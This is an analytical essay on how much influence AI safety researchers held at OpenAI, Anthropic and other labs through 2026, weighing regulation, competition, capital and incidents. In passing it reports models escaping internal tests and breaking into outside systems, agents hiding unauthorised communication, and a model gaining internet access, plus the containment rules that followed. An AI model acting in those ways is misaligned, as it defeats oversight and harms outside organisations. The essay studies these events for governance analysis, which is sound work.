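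The researchers might have a claim under SB 53 if they had also raised a protected concern with a manager. They would have to show that this warning contributed to their dismissal, and OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them anyway for mishandling information. Nothing public shows that they gave such a warning before the firings. Their October letter can't support this claim, because they wrote it after losing their jobs.

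If OpenAI did authorise Korbak to share the information, he wouldn't need a whistleblower law to justify sharing it, but he might still need one to get his job back.

There is a good reason not to protect disclosures to outside groups. Details of OpenAI's infrastructure could help a competitor or a hacker, and a small nonprofit may be easier to break into than OpenAI. But METR had expertise that a state prosecutor's office may lack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents in the same week as the firings. An employee with evidence of a violation could have given it to Bonta's office with legal protection, but would have risked their job by giving it to METR.

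Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting disclosures to a short list of approved evaluators bound by strict security rules. The list could include the FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors.

If the researchers are right about the chilling effect, OpenAI's employees may also withhold information from METR and the other outside assessors the company invited that November. OpenAI could make it safer for employees to speak openly by stating in writing what they may tell the assessors and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

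## What gave safety researchers influence in 2026?

Whistleblower laws gave safety staff little leverage, but some AI researchers still gained influence in 2026. Curi reported in October that a small group of researchers at OpenAI and other leading companies was challenging executives, shaping policy and complicating negotiations with Washington. She concluded that some had nearly as much influence as Sam Altman or Dario Amodei over the terms of the debate on AI safety and regulation.

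These researchers seem to have had influence mainly because they were hard to replace, and they affected their companies' politics more than their launches. Accidents explain the year's costliest safety decisions, two pauses in training at OpenAI, better than the researchers' influence does. Meanwhile, OpenAI's safety teams lost several leaders and their separate line of management.

### Who gains from each kind of pressure

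Official pressure, safety incidents and a shortage of researchers should each give influence to different people. If a government wants test results, a company needs testers and policy staff who deal with officials. After an accident, executives need people who understand what went wrong, such as alignment and security researchers. A shortage gives influence to the researchers whose departure would hurt the company most, usually those who build the models, whether or not they work on safety.

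Suppose an executive's $25 million political donation annoys 50 of the company's top model builders and raises each one's chance of leaving by one percentage point. If each would cost $100 million to replace, the expected cost to the company is $50 million, twice the size of the donation. If the 50 were testers who would each cost $2 million to replace, the expected cost would be only $1 million. These figures are invented, but they show why a company might listen to its model builders about politics and still overrule its testers about a launch.

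This kind of leverage isn't inherently tied to safety. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed the letter calling for Altman's return, and the directors who had fired him lost the dispute. In 2026, many of the company's most valuable researchers happened to want more caution.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The first big clash of 2026 came in February, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

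According to Curi, researchers complicated Anthropic's later efforts to strike a deal, which is a smaller role than causing the refusal. Anthropic's leaders had their own reasons for the restrictions, and their staff made the restrictions harder to give up. Official pressure can't explain the staff's influence, because officials were pushing the company to give up the restrictions.

Google's researchers were also hard to replace, but they had less effect. The company signed an agreement with the Pentagon for "all lawful uses" of its AI, and the newsletter Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported that the deal had "blindsided" Google's own AI researchers. Employees who learn of a deal only after it is signed can still leave, but they can't use the threat of leaving to stop it.

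### Leading the Future

OpenAI's employees had more success against Leading the Future, a super PAC formed in 2025 to elect candidates friendly to the AI industry. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. Leading the Future campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation or limits on data centres. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna promised it a total of $50 million, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026).

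OpenAI did not spend its own money on the election. In February, after Anthropic gave $20 million to a group campaigning for more regulation, Chris Lehane told OpenAI's staff that the company would not make similar donations because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. He added that employees could support whomever they liked (Gold, in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*).

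In May, OpenAI employees pressed Lehane about the company's relationship with Leading the Future. On 1 June, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which stated that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that no outside political group spoke for the company. The biggest political donors among OpenAI's staff gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York, and to groups backing him. Bores supported states' right to pass AI safety laws, and Brockman wanted him to lose the June primary (Pho and Waldron, 2026, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*).

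At the end of September, the New York Times reported that Brockman would not give the second half of the money. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), he told staff that the matter had become "so much of a distraction". In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) used internal Slack messages to describe the dispute and credited employees with the reversal.

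This is the best public example from 2026 of employees changing an executive's decision. Brockman gave his explanation to the staff, and the distraction he cited inside the company is consistent with a worry about keeping researchers. But he also faced a lot of criticism from outside, and the midterms were five weeks away, so it's hard to say how much of the change was due to employees.

The victory was also limited. Brockman was deciding how to spend his own money, and cancelling a donation does not give testers more time with a model. The first $25 million had already gone to Leading the Future, which had other backers, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Three weeks later, The Business Index's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Wants AI Safeguards Yet His $25 Million Backs Candidates* (2026) was still criticising him for signing a safety accord while paying for a campaign against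 state AI rules.

### The July accidents and the petition

In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had escaped from internal tests and broken into other organisations' systems, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents communicated with one another without authorisation and tried to hide it, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Researchers had warned of such behaviour for years, and executives now had examples from their own companies.

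On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that companies may soon automate AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting models. It argues that intense competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They want governments to be able to arrange a pause, but they don't ask for one.

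The accidents probably brought the petition attention and signatures. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese report on the petition, calls them the trigger, but the petition's argument is about automated research, which the accidents did not involve. The organisers had also verified 1,134 signatures by the end of the first day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), so they had presumably been collecting them for some time.

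Many of the 1,171 people who eventually signed the petition were company leaders. They include Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Both companies endorsed the petition from their official accounts. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), 394 of the signatories, about a third, worked at OpenAI. If the leaders already agreed with their staff, the petition is evidence of a shared opinion and doesn't show that either group persuaded the other.

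Meta's leaders disagreed. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and its director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue, signed. According to Huxiu, Mark Zuckerberg wrote the same day that preaching AI doom and centralising control was the more dangerous idea. Meta's senior researchers could evidently contradict their chief executive in public, but there is no sign that they changed his mind.

Some critics suspected that the companies wanted regulation because they were losing their lead, and a rule that slowed everyone would indeed help a company in that position. But that motive fits executives better than it fits hundreds of individual researchers. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote in his comment on the petition that he wanted companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

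### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might wipe out humanity by 2030. He had spent three years working on how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race", according to Fortune (2026).

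Within about a day the post had more than 115 million views. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). This weakens the common suspicion that AI employees who give such warnings are exaggerating the power of their products to raise the company's value.

The response from Coxon's colleagues was more unusual than his resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising models more capable than their supervisors, also supported Coxon (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Fortune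 (2026) counted at least five notable safety resignations or mass statements since 2023 and named Hubinger's public support as one way Coxon's resignation differed from the others.

Coxon's resignation clearly drew public attention. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that calls for a slowdown from the heads of frontier companies in the following days drew more. It is much harder to name a company decision that Coxon caused. OpenAI announced its support for four Californian AI bills the day after his post, but it can hardly have reviewed them all overnight. On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The timing makes it more plausible that Coxon influenced this promise, although OpenAI had already worked with outside auditors over the summer.

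Coxon also didn't work on a safety team, so his departure isn't evidence of how many safety staff were leaving Anthropic. Hubinger and Marks were still there.

### Two pauses and new rules at OpenAI

On 18 August, according to Axios, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. On 20 September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI resumed this work on 1 October, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published that November.

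The September pause is strong evidence that incidents can change decisions. Stopping its most important training for 11 days put OpenAI at a disadvantage against its competitors, and no American law required it to stop. But public evidence doesn't show whether a safety researcher, an executive or the board asked for the pause. Eleven days before it began, Lehane had written that OpenAI would "slow or stop" development when it could not make a system safe enough. A researcher who wanted a pause could have quoted that sentence to a reluctant manager, though it's possible that no manager was reluctant.

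In November OpenAI described several lasting changes. It now runs frontier training without live internet access and uses its strongest models to continually test the containment. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, written arguments backed by evidence that a system is safe enough. It requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

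The content of these rules suggests that accidents were their main cause. The summer's break-ins happened during tests, so a review just before launch would have come too late. Cutting off internet access and stopping a training job address exactly what had gone wrong, and American laws in force did not cover either measure. OpenAI had started on the rules earlier. It had already required an alignment evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, before the model was used more widely inside the company.

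A safety case could strengthen safety staff by shifting the burden of proof. Testers who want to delay a launch usually have to show that the model is dangerous, but under a safety case, the people who want to launch have to show that it is safe. How much this helps depends on who judges the argument. If a research leader approves the case for their own project, testers gain little except a document they can criticise.

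For most of the year's decisions, several kinds of pressure were present at once:

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Best public evidence of the cause | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic refuses unrestricted military use | Its leaders' own limits | The Pentagon pushes the other way |
| 1 June | OpenAI distances itself from Leading the Future | Employees' questions in May | Public criticism of the group |
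| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause of some training | The July accidents | The petition; calls for stricter laws |
| 9 September | OpenAI backs four Californian bills | Disputed between the company and its employees | The legislature had already passed the bills |
| 20 September | OpenAI stops training its most capable models | A model gained limited internet access | Coxon's resignation; the White House accord nine days later |
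| 30 September | Press reports that Brockman has dropped his second gift | Employees' objections | Outside criticism; the midterms |
| November | OpenAI announces new containment rules and reviews | The year's accidents | FTC subpoenas; questions from European regulators |

### What moved OpenAI towards regulation

Employees told Curi that they had pushed OpenAI towards regulation, and the company did support a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an auditing bill in California. OpenAI instead attributed this to the progress of its own technology. Lehane (2026) gave the same reason in more detail in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writing that OpenAI had reconsidered some bills "in light of the recent jump in capabilities".

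The timing offers some evidence that employees had influence. OpenAI issued a statement distancing itself from Leading the Future on 1 June, weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face and about three months before it released Astra. Neither event can explain the statement, but the questions employees asked in May could. Lovely reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, showed staff a preview of the statement that day, which suggests that they were an important part of its audience. The statement concerned political groups, however, and did not commit OpenAI to any particular bill.

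OpenAI's explanation is more convincing for August and September. By then it had seen its models cause serious accidents, and it asked California for monitoring and disclosure rules that closely matched those accidents. The explanation is less convincing for all four bills that Lehane endorsed on 9 September, because one of them protects children who use companion chatbots, which has little to do with how quickly AI can automate research. Lehane also listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI had supported, although a year earlier he had asked California to let companies comply by following other rules instead.

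Ordinary politics can explain some of what both accounts leave out, since a company that expects to lose a fight over regulation has good reason to support it, whatever its researchers think. OpenAI could no longer stop the four bills in the legislature, which had already passed them and sent them to Governor Newsom. That same week, Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported that the company had made three senior hires for state policy as efforts to regulate AI intensified in both parties.

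The two accounts also partly overlap. OpenAI refers to "what we're seeing in our own technology", and researchers see it first and explain it to everyone else. Lehane's post cites an essay in which Pachocki, the chief scientist, calls for "extreme caution". Researchers may therefore have influenced OpenAI by informing its executives as well as by threatening to leave. Influence gained by informing executives should last longer, since it doesn't depend on the job market.

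Officials in Washington also noticed the researchers' influence, and some disliked it. A source close to the administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. The source may have preferred to negotiate with executives alone. But a White House official called the company an incredible partner and pointed to the September accord.

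### Prominent researchers and safety teams

At OpenAI in 2026, a famous researcher's influence and a safety team's authority moved in opposite directions. Chen signed the petition the same month he put the safety teams under a research leader. Axios cited a WIRED report that the teams responsible for aligning the most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation just as those models were found to be escaping their tests. Meanwhile, Brockman, whom employees were criticising over his donations, was becoming more involved at every level of the company.

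Jasmine Wang's ideas were also very influential, but she lost her job at OpenAI. According to the dismissed researchers' letter, she coined the term "pacing", which the petition made popular, and helped lead the company's work on safety cases. OpenAI fired her at the start of October, denying that the decision was related to safety concerns, and announced its use of safety cases the following month.

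Mikita Balesni, who lost his job at the same time, had been working with other companies on an agreement to keep models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. Korbak and colleagues write that he discussed this work with board members and top executives and believed that senior people supported him. Such access is valuable, but his was informal. The support he believed he had did not protect him when OpenAI decided that he had broken its rules, and he had no formal authority over the agreement that would have continued after he lost his job.

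Their letter asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise about independent evaluators, and in November the company invited in four outside organisations, including METR. This suggests the dismissals did not end its cooperation with outsiders. It is less clear whether employees speak to those outsiders as freely as before. The three researchers wrote that if conduct that had been normal a month earlier could now get someone fired, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

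### Whether to leave or stay

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* on 8 October, a week after the dismissals and five days after David Robinson announced that he had quit OpenAI.

Safety researchers have good reasons to leave frontier AI companies. Their presence makes a company look responsible, which helps it recruit, sell and lobby even if it ignores their advice. Those who leave can publish without their employer's permission and can advise governments, as Miles Brundage now does in Europe. Many resignations at once would also hurt a company far more than a petition would.

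But people who leave lose their access to unreleased models, and the summer's accidents all involved tests that outsiders couldn't see. SB 53 protects employees who warn the state about a catastrophic risk, but someone who left a year ago may have nothing current to report. Hubinger's reply to Coxon got attention partly because he still ran a team at Anthropic. Brockman's staff could put pressure on him because they still worked for him. Although the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had more reason than most to tell their friends to quit, they urged their former colleagues to stay vigilant and "keep holding OpenAI to its mission".

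Whether a researcher should stay or leave probably depends on the job. A company is less able to build its next model after someone like Coxon leaves, so a researcher in a similar job who thinks development is going too fast has a strong reason to follow him. If a tester leaves, the company can still build the same model, with one fewer person checking it. Testers who can still get a launch delayed should probably stay, while those who have lost several arguments for a delay in a row have much less to lose by taking Bengio's advice.

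## Was it regulation, competition or capital?

Competition explains the timing of most changes in safety staff's influence better than regulation does. When companies were hurrying to match a rival, testers lost time and safety reports came late, regardless of federal policy. Regulation does better at explaining formal powers, such as a committee's right to delay a launch. The effect of investors' money is the hardest to judge, because a richer company has more reason to hurry but also more to lose from an accident.

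### The race between models

Competitive pressure began before regulatory pressure. Google's managers declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2022, and on 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first public Claude model. Altman asked the Senate to introduce licensing for AI two months later. In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which its testers had one week to examine, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The conference is a more likely reason for that date than any legislative activity.

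The biggest shock came when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, a one-day record at the time, because investors feared that good models might need far fewer chips. Altman called R1 impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, that week and Deep Research two days later. It published the system card for Deep Research late. Chief executives rarely say in public that a competitor has changed their launch schedule, so Altman's post is unusually good evidence for the competition explanation.

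Competition didn't ease afterwards. Altman declared his own code red in December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3. By June 2026 Anthropic was in the lead, largely because it had focused early on business customers, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Google was planning to raise $80 billion to catch up. Axios reported that Greg Brockman was building a leadership team that summer to help OpenAI overtake Anthropic among business customers. OpenAI's safety leaders were leaving during the same weeks.

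Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, treats this race as a collective action problem. Every company might prefer that all of them be careful, but each gains by hurrying while the others wait. He grants that a company may profit from safety if customers demand it or the company fears costly regulation. On this view, regulation and competition aren't really alternative explanations, since regulation matters mainly by offsetting the pressure to race.

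### Money and its conditions

Both OpenAI and Anthropic raised money on a scale that would have seemed absurd in 2023:

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Microsoft reportedly invests $10 billion | Amazon and Google promise up to $6 billion |
| October 2024 | Raises $6.6 billion at a value of $157 billion | |
| March 2025 | Announces a round of up to $40 billion at $300 billion | Raises $3.5 billion at $61.5 billion |
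| September 2025 | | Raises $13 billion at $183 billion |
| October 2025 | Completes its corporate restructuring | |
| February 2026 | | Raises $30 billion at $380 billion |
| June 2026 | Files to list shares; valued at $852 billion | Files to list shares; valued at $965 billion |

The June valuations come from CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* and Dina (2026), *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*. OpenAI's valuation followed a $122 billion financing round, according to Richmond (2026), *Sam Altman's OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO, Eyes $850+ Billion Valuation*.

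Revenue grew even faster than the valuations. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, an AI-written summary of the company's filing, gives Anthropic's revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

This growth made delays more expensive. Suppose that a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 5% and that testers ask for two more weeks. At the 2023 revenue rate, the wait would have cost about $80,000. At the late 2026 rate, it would cost about $130 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about 12 times the first figure but less than 1% of the second. A rule with fixed penalties would therefore have lost most of its deterrent effect over these three years, even without opposition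 from Washington.

Spending commitments add to the pressure. According to Nolan, Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that some of these agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their use fairly quickly. A company in that position needs to keep releasing models that people want to buy.

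Investors' published conditions concerned control and corporate form, not safety. Those who bought into OpenAI in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if it didn't become a for-profit company within two years. The Japanese investor SoftBank could halve the $40 billion round of March 2025 if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of that year. Anthropic conceded less to its investors. Its strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, according to Anthropic, so they can't easily use a shareholder vote to hurry a launch, though they could still refuse to put in more money.

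### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a profit-making arm in 2019, which the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, had a say in the plan. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed the restructuring on 28 October.

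The two officials obtained terms that directly concern safety. The Safety and Security Committee stayed with the nonprofit's board and kept the power to require safeguards, up to halting a release. On safety and security questions, the new corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

OpenAI's restructuring is probably the best American example of regulators protecting formal safety authority during the retreat period. OpenAI needed a new structure to keep its investors' money. State officials could obstruct the change, and they used that leverage to make the directors' safety committee harder to abolish. Their leverage came from the company's need for capital, not from AI law. The terms protect the committee but do not give testers more time with a model.

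### Do investors want more safety or less?

A company that sells shares to the public must tell buyers about the risks. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its filing on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and published the full document in October. Mills counted over 90 pages of risk factors. Anthropic warns there that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, and discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Listing shares may therefore give testers the same kind of leverage with a company's lawyers as a reporting law does.

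In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes treats misbehaving models as a real investment risk. He lists legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and damage to the trust of business customers. Some arithmetic supports him. If an accident cut Anthropic's $965 billion value by 1%, shareholders would lose almost $10 billion. Testing that reduced the chance of that accident from 2% to 1% would be worth about $97 million to them, roughly three-quarters of the $130 million cost of the two-week delay. Slightly different assumptions would make the delay worthwhile.

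Investors' fear of accidents is a limited incentive for safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces discipline companies best over small risks and products that hurt their own customers, and worst over catastrophes that mostly harm other people. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it doesn't account for damage beyond that amount. An accident at one company may also hurt the whole industry's reputation, so the company responsible bears only part of the loss. Shareholders therefore have more reason to pay for a model that doesn't delete a customer's files than for research on whether a future model might escape human control.

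OpenAI's postponed listing shows how hard it is to infer motives from financial decisions. In September 2026 Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that the company was putting safety first. But in June, before its July accidents, OpenAI was reportedly already considering the same delay in the hope of a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). By December it had cut a planned private fundraising from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it expected (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). Safety may have been one reason for the delay, but it was also the reason that reflected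 best on the company.

Poor market conditions had left Anthropic as the only company on a once-busy autumn calendar of technology listings, according to *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*. Early reports valued it at $2 trillion (The Express Tribune's *Anthropic delays IPO launch* (2026)), but by November some investors were talking of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion (EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Leaves Valuation Undecided Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026)). Its shares were due to start trading on 19 November (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff this week*), which is too recent for shareholders to have had any visible effect on its safety staff.

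### What each explanation predicts

If one of these pressures dominated, the record since 2023 should have a particular shape:

| | Regulation | Competition | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Standing rises in 2023 and 2024 and falls after the November 2024 election | Standing falls when a rival catches up or pulls ahead | Standing falls when a company must meet targets to raise money |
| Companies | Those with most to fear from punishment change most | Those that are behind cut the most corners | Those that need outside money cut the most; Google and Meta, with large profits, cut the least |
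| Jurisdictions | Staff covered by European law keep more influence | Little difference, because the same rivals compete everywhere | Little difference |
| 2026 | Standing recovers from April | No recovery while the race continues | Recovery only if investors fear accidents more than delays |

The timing suggests that competition better explains the companies' decisions, while regulation explains their documents. OpenAI had cut its testing time and lost much of its safety staff before the 2024 US election, while the threat of rules was still growing. Anthropic also added its clause about competitors to its policy before the election, in October 2024. But frameworks, thresholds and a stronger board committee all appeared in 2023 and 2024, as expected if regulation prompted them.

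Differences between companies are strong evidence against capital as a general explanation. Google and Meta pay for AI largely out of advertising profits, yet both published late or thin safety reports in the spring of 2025, while Anthropic, which depended on outside investors, did not. Competition explains the differences better, with OpenAI's rushed launch of GPT-4o as the main exception. Regulation explains them worst, because companies under the same federal government moved in opposite directions.

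The most promising evidence that regulation made a difference comes from comparing jurisdictions, but there is very little of it. Meta's European reviewers apparently kept more of their role than those elsewhere, but they mostly did ordinary privacy work. There is no comparable public example involving dangerous-capability testers.

Regulation, competition and capital don't explain the events of 2026 very well. Official pressure returned in April, but in July OpenAI put its safety teams under a research leader. It paused training twice, but only in August and September, after accidents. Competition can't explain those pauses, which helped OpenAI's rivals. Pressure from investors is also an unlikely cause, since they gain little from idle chips. Incidents are a better explanation for both the pauses and the containment rules that followed.

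### An illustrative comparison of signatories and Meta

Four of the five companies signed at least the safety chapter of the EU code in 2025, and Meta refused. If signing raised the standing of safety staff, the signatories should have improved more than Meta did. The scores below are invented for illustration, although they follow the public record as closely as a crude scale allows. Each indicator runs from 0 to 2:

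- **Framework:** 0 for none, 1 for one that lacks conditions for halting development or isn't yet in operation, 2 for one that has both.
- **Release check:** 0 if the company identifies nobody, 1 for a vaguely described group, 2 for a named officer or committee that can hold up a release.
- **Safety report:** 0 for none, 1 for a late or very thin one, 2 for a full one at launch.

For each company, the report score compares one prominent launch in 2024 with one in 2025. The pairs are GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for Google, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 for Meta, Grok 2 and Grok 4 for xAI, and Claude 3 and Claude 4 for Anthropic.

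| Company | Framework, 2024 → 2025 | Release check | Safety report | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 6 → 6 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 1 → 0 | 5 → 4 | −1 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 4 → 4 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 2 | +2 |
| Meta | 0 → 2 | 0 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 4 | +2 |

The signatories' average change is (0 − 1 + 0 + 2) ÷ 4, or +0.25, which is 1.75 below Meta's change of +2. Taken at face value, the companies that signed did worse than Meta, the one that refused.

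The comparison can't be taken at face value. Meta and xAI gained points because they started with no framework and had promised in Seoul to write one, while Anthropic already had full marks. Most of the 2025 events also happened before the code was ready to sign. And the EU AI Act bound Meta as well, so the comparison could at best measure the effect of signing the code, not of European law.

The result also depends on individual scoring judgements. Anyone who accepts OpenAI's reason for giving GPT-4.1 no system card might score o3 instead, which had a full one at launch. OpenAI's report score for 2025 then rises from 0 to 2, its overall change becomes +1, and the comparison moves from −1.75 to −1.25. If OpenAI's original score stands but Meta's framework scores 1 instead of 2, because of its narrow definition of a critical risk, the comparison moves from −1.75 to −0.75. A one-point change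 at Meta moves the comparison four times as far as a one-point change at a signatory, because Meta is the only company in the comparison group.

With only five companies, a permutation test cannot give a statistically significant result at the usual 0.05 level. The test treats each company in turn as the lone non-signatory and repeats the subtraction. If signing made no difference and every company was equally likely to refuse, the real arrangement would still be the most favourable to signing one time in five, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.2. With these scores the p-value is 1, because every other arrangement is at least as favourable to signing.

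xAI signed only one chapter, so it could count as a second non-signatory. There are ten ways to choose two companies from five, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 1/10. The three remaining signatories would average −0.33 against +2 for Meta and xAI, a difference of −2.33. Even a perfect result in favour of signing would have been unconvincing, and companies don't refuse codes at random anyway.

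Rost scored six ways of governing AI on a similar scale and warned that another analyst could reasonably disagree with borderline ratings, and that six cases can suggest patterns but can't establish causes. Both warnings apply here too. Having several people score the companies separately would help with the disagreements, but there would still be few companies that refused to sign.

### Why the causes are tangled

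The federal government justified deregulation by pointing to competition. Trump's order replacing Biden's aimed at American dominance in AI, and he called DeepSeek's success a "wake-up call" for American industry. If fear of China both weakened the rules and shortened safety tests, regulation and testing would have declined together even if neither affected the other. DeepSeek's R1 model can't have caused the revocation of Biden's order, though, because it came out on the same day and the Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024.

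The companies also helped create the political climate they were responding to. In March 2025 OpenAI, Google and Meta all asked for relief from state rules, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge those rules. Even when weaker safety practices follow weaker rules, the rules may not be the cause. A company that had already decided to move faster would lobby for weaker rules, so both would result from its decision. The same problem appeared in reverse in 2026, since some OpenAI employees say they pushed the company towards supporting regulation.

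Incidents make it harder to separate the causes because they change the law and the company at the same time. The Hugging Face break-in led to official investigations, a request for stricter Californian rules and new containment at OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI faced much of the same official pressure in August and September, but none of them appears to have announced a pause like OpenAI's. This is some evidence that the accident caused the pause, rather than official pressure, but it is weakened by the case of Anthropic, which had accidents of its own and doesn't appear to have announced a pause either.

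Regulation and capital also affect each other. After the government's intervention against Anthropic's models in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that investors should have expected it and that such reactive regulation has a "chilling effect" on research. Anthropic warns investors that its stance on safety could lead to "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. In most industries, by contrast, a safety department protects the share price from regulators.

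Antitrust law may make the race worse. An agreement among competitors to delay their models could look like an illegal agreement to restrict output, and Felstead argues that fear of this may discourage companies from cooperating on safety at all. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what antitrust law allows. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's share filing that the company won't slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI speeds up its own research. A company with those beliefs needs either a rule or a lawful agreement with competitors before its safety staff can win an argument for a long pause.

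### The best cases for and against a regulatory effect

Regulation seems to have slowed a decline in safety teams' influence that would otherwise have been much steeper. Since 2023, the cost of a delay has risen more than a thousandfold at Anthropic, a Chinese company has nearly caught up with American ones, and the federal government has told companies to go faster. If competition had been the only force, safety frameworks, risk officers and board committees would probably have disappeared or shrunk by now. Most of them survived, and several companies added more. Governments influenced many of these structures. OpenAI tied its first framework to its White House commitments, Meta and xAI wrote theirs after promising to in Seoul, and two attorneys general secured the position of OpenAI's committee. Anthropic named the anti-regulatory climate as a reason for dropping its commitment to pause.

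The case against regulation as the explanation starts with decisions that required a company to give something up, such as chips or time. Executives refused chips to Superalignment while regulation seemed likely, and the leadership conflict explains the refusals better. They gave GPT-4o's testers a week because they had fixed a launch date. They paused training in 2026 after models misbehaved. When officials forced a delay in June 2026, they dealt with the company directly, and safety staff had no visible part in it. There is still no public example of an American executive granting testers more time because a regulator might ask about it. Regulation best explains the easiest steps a company can take, such as publishing a policy or naming a committee.

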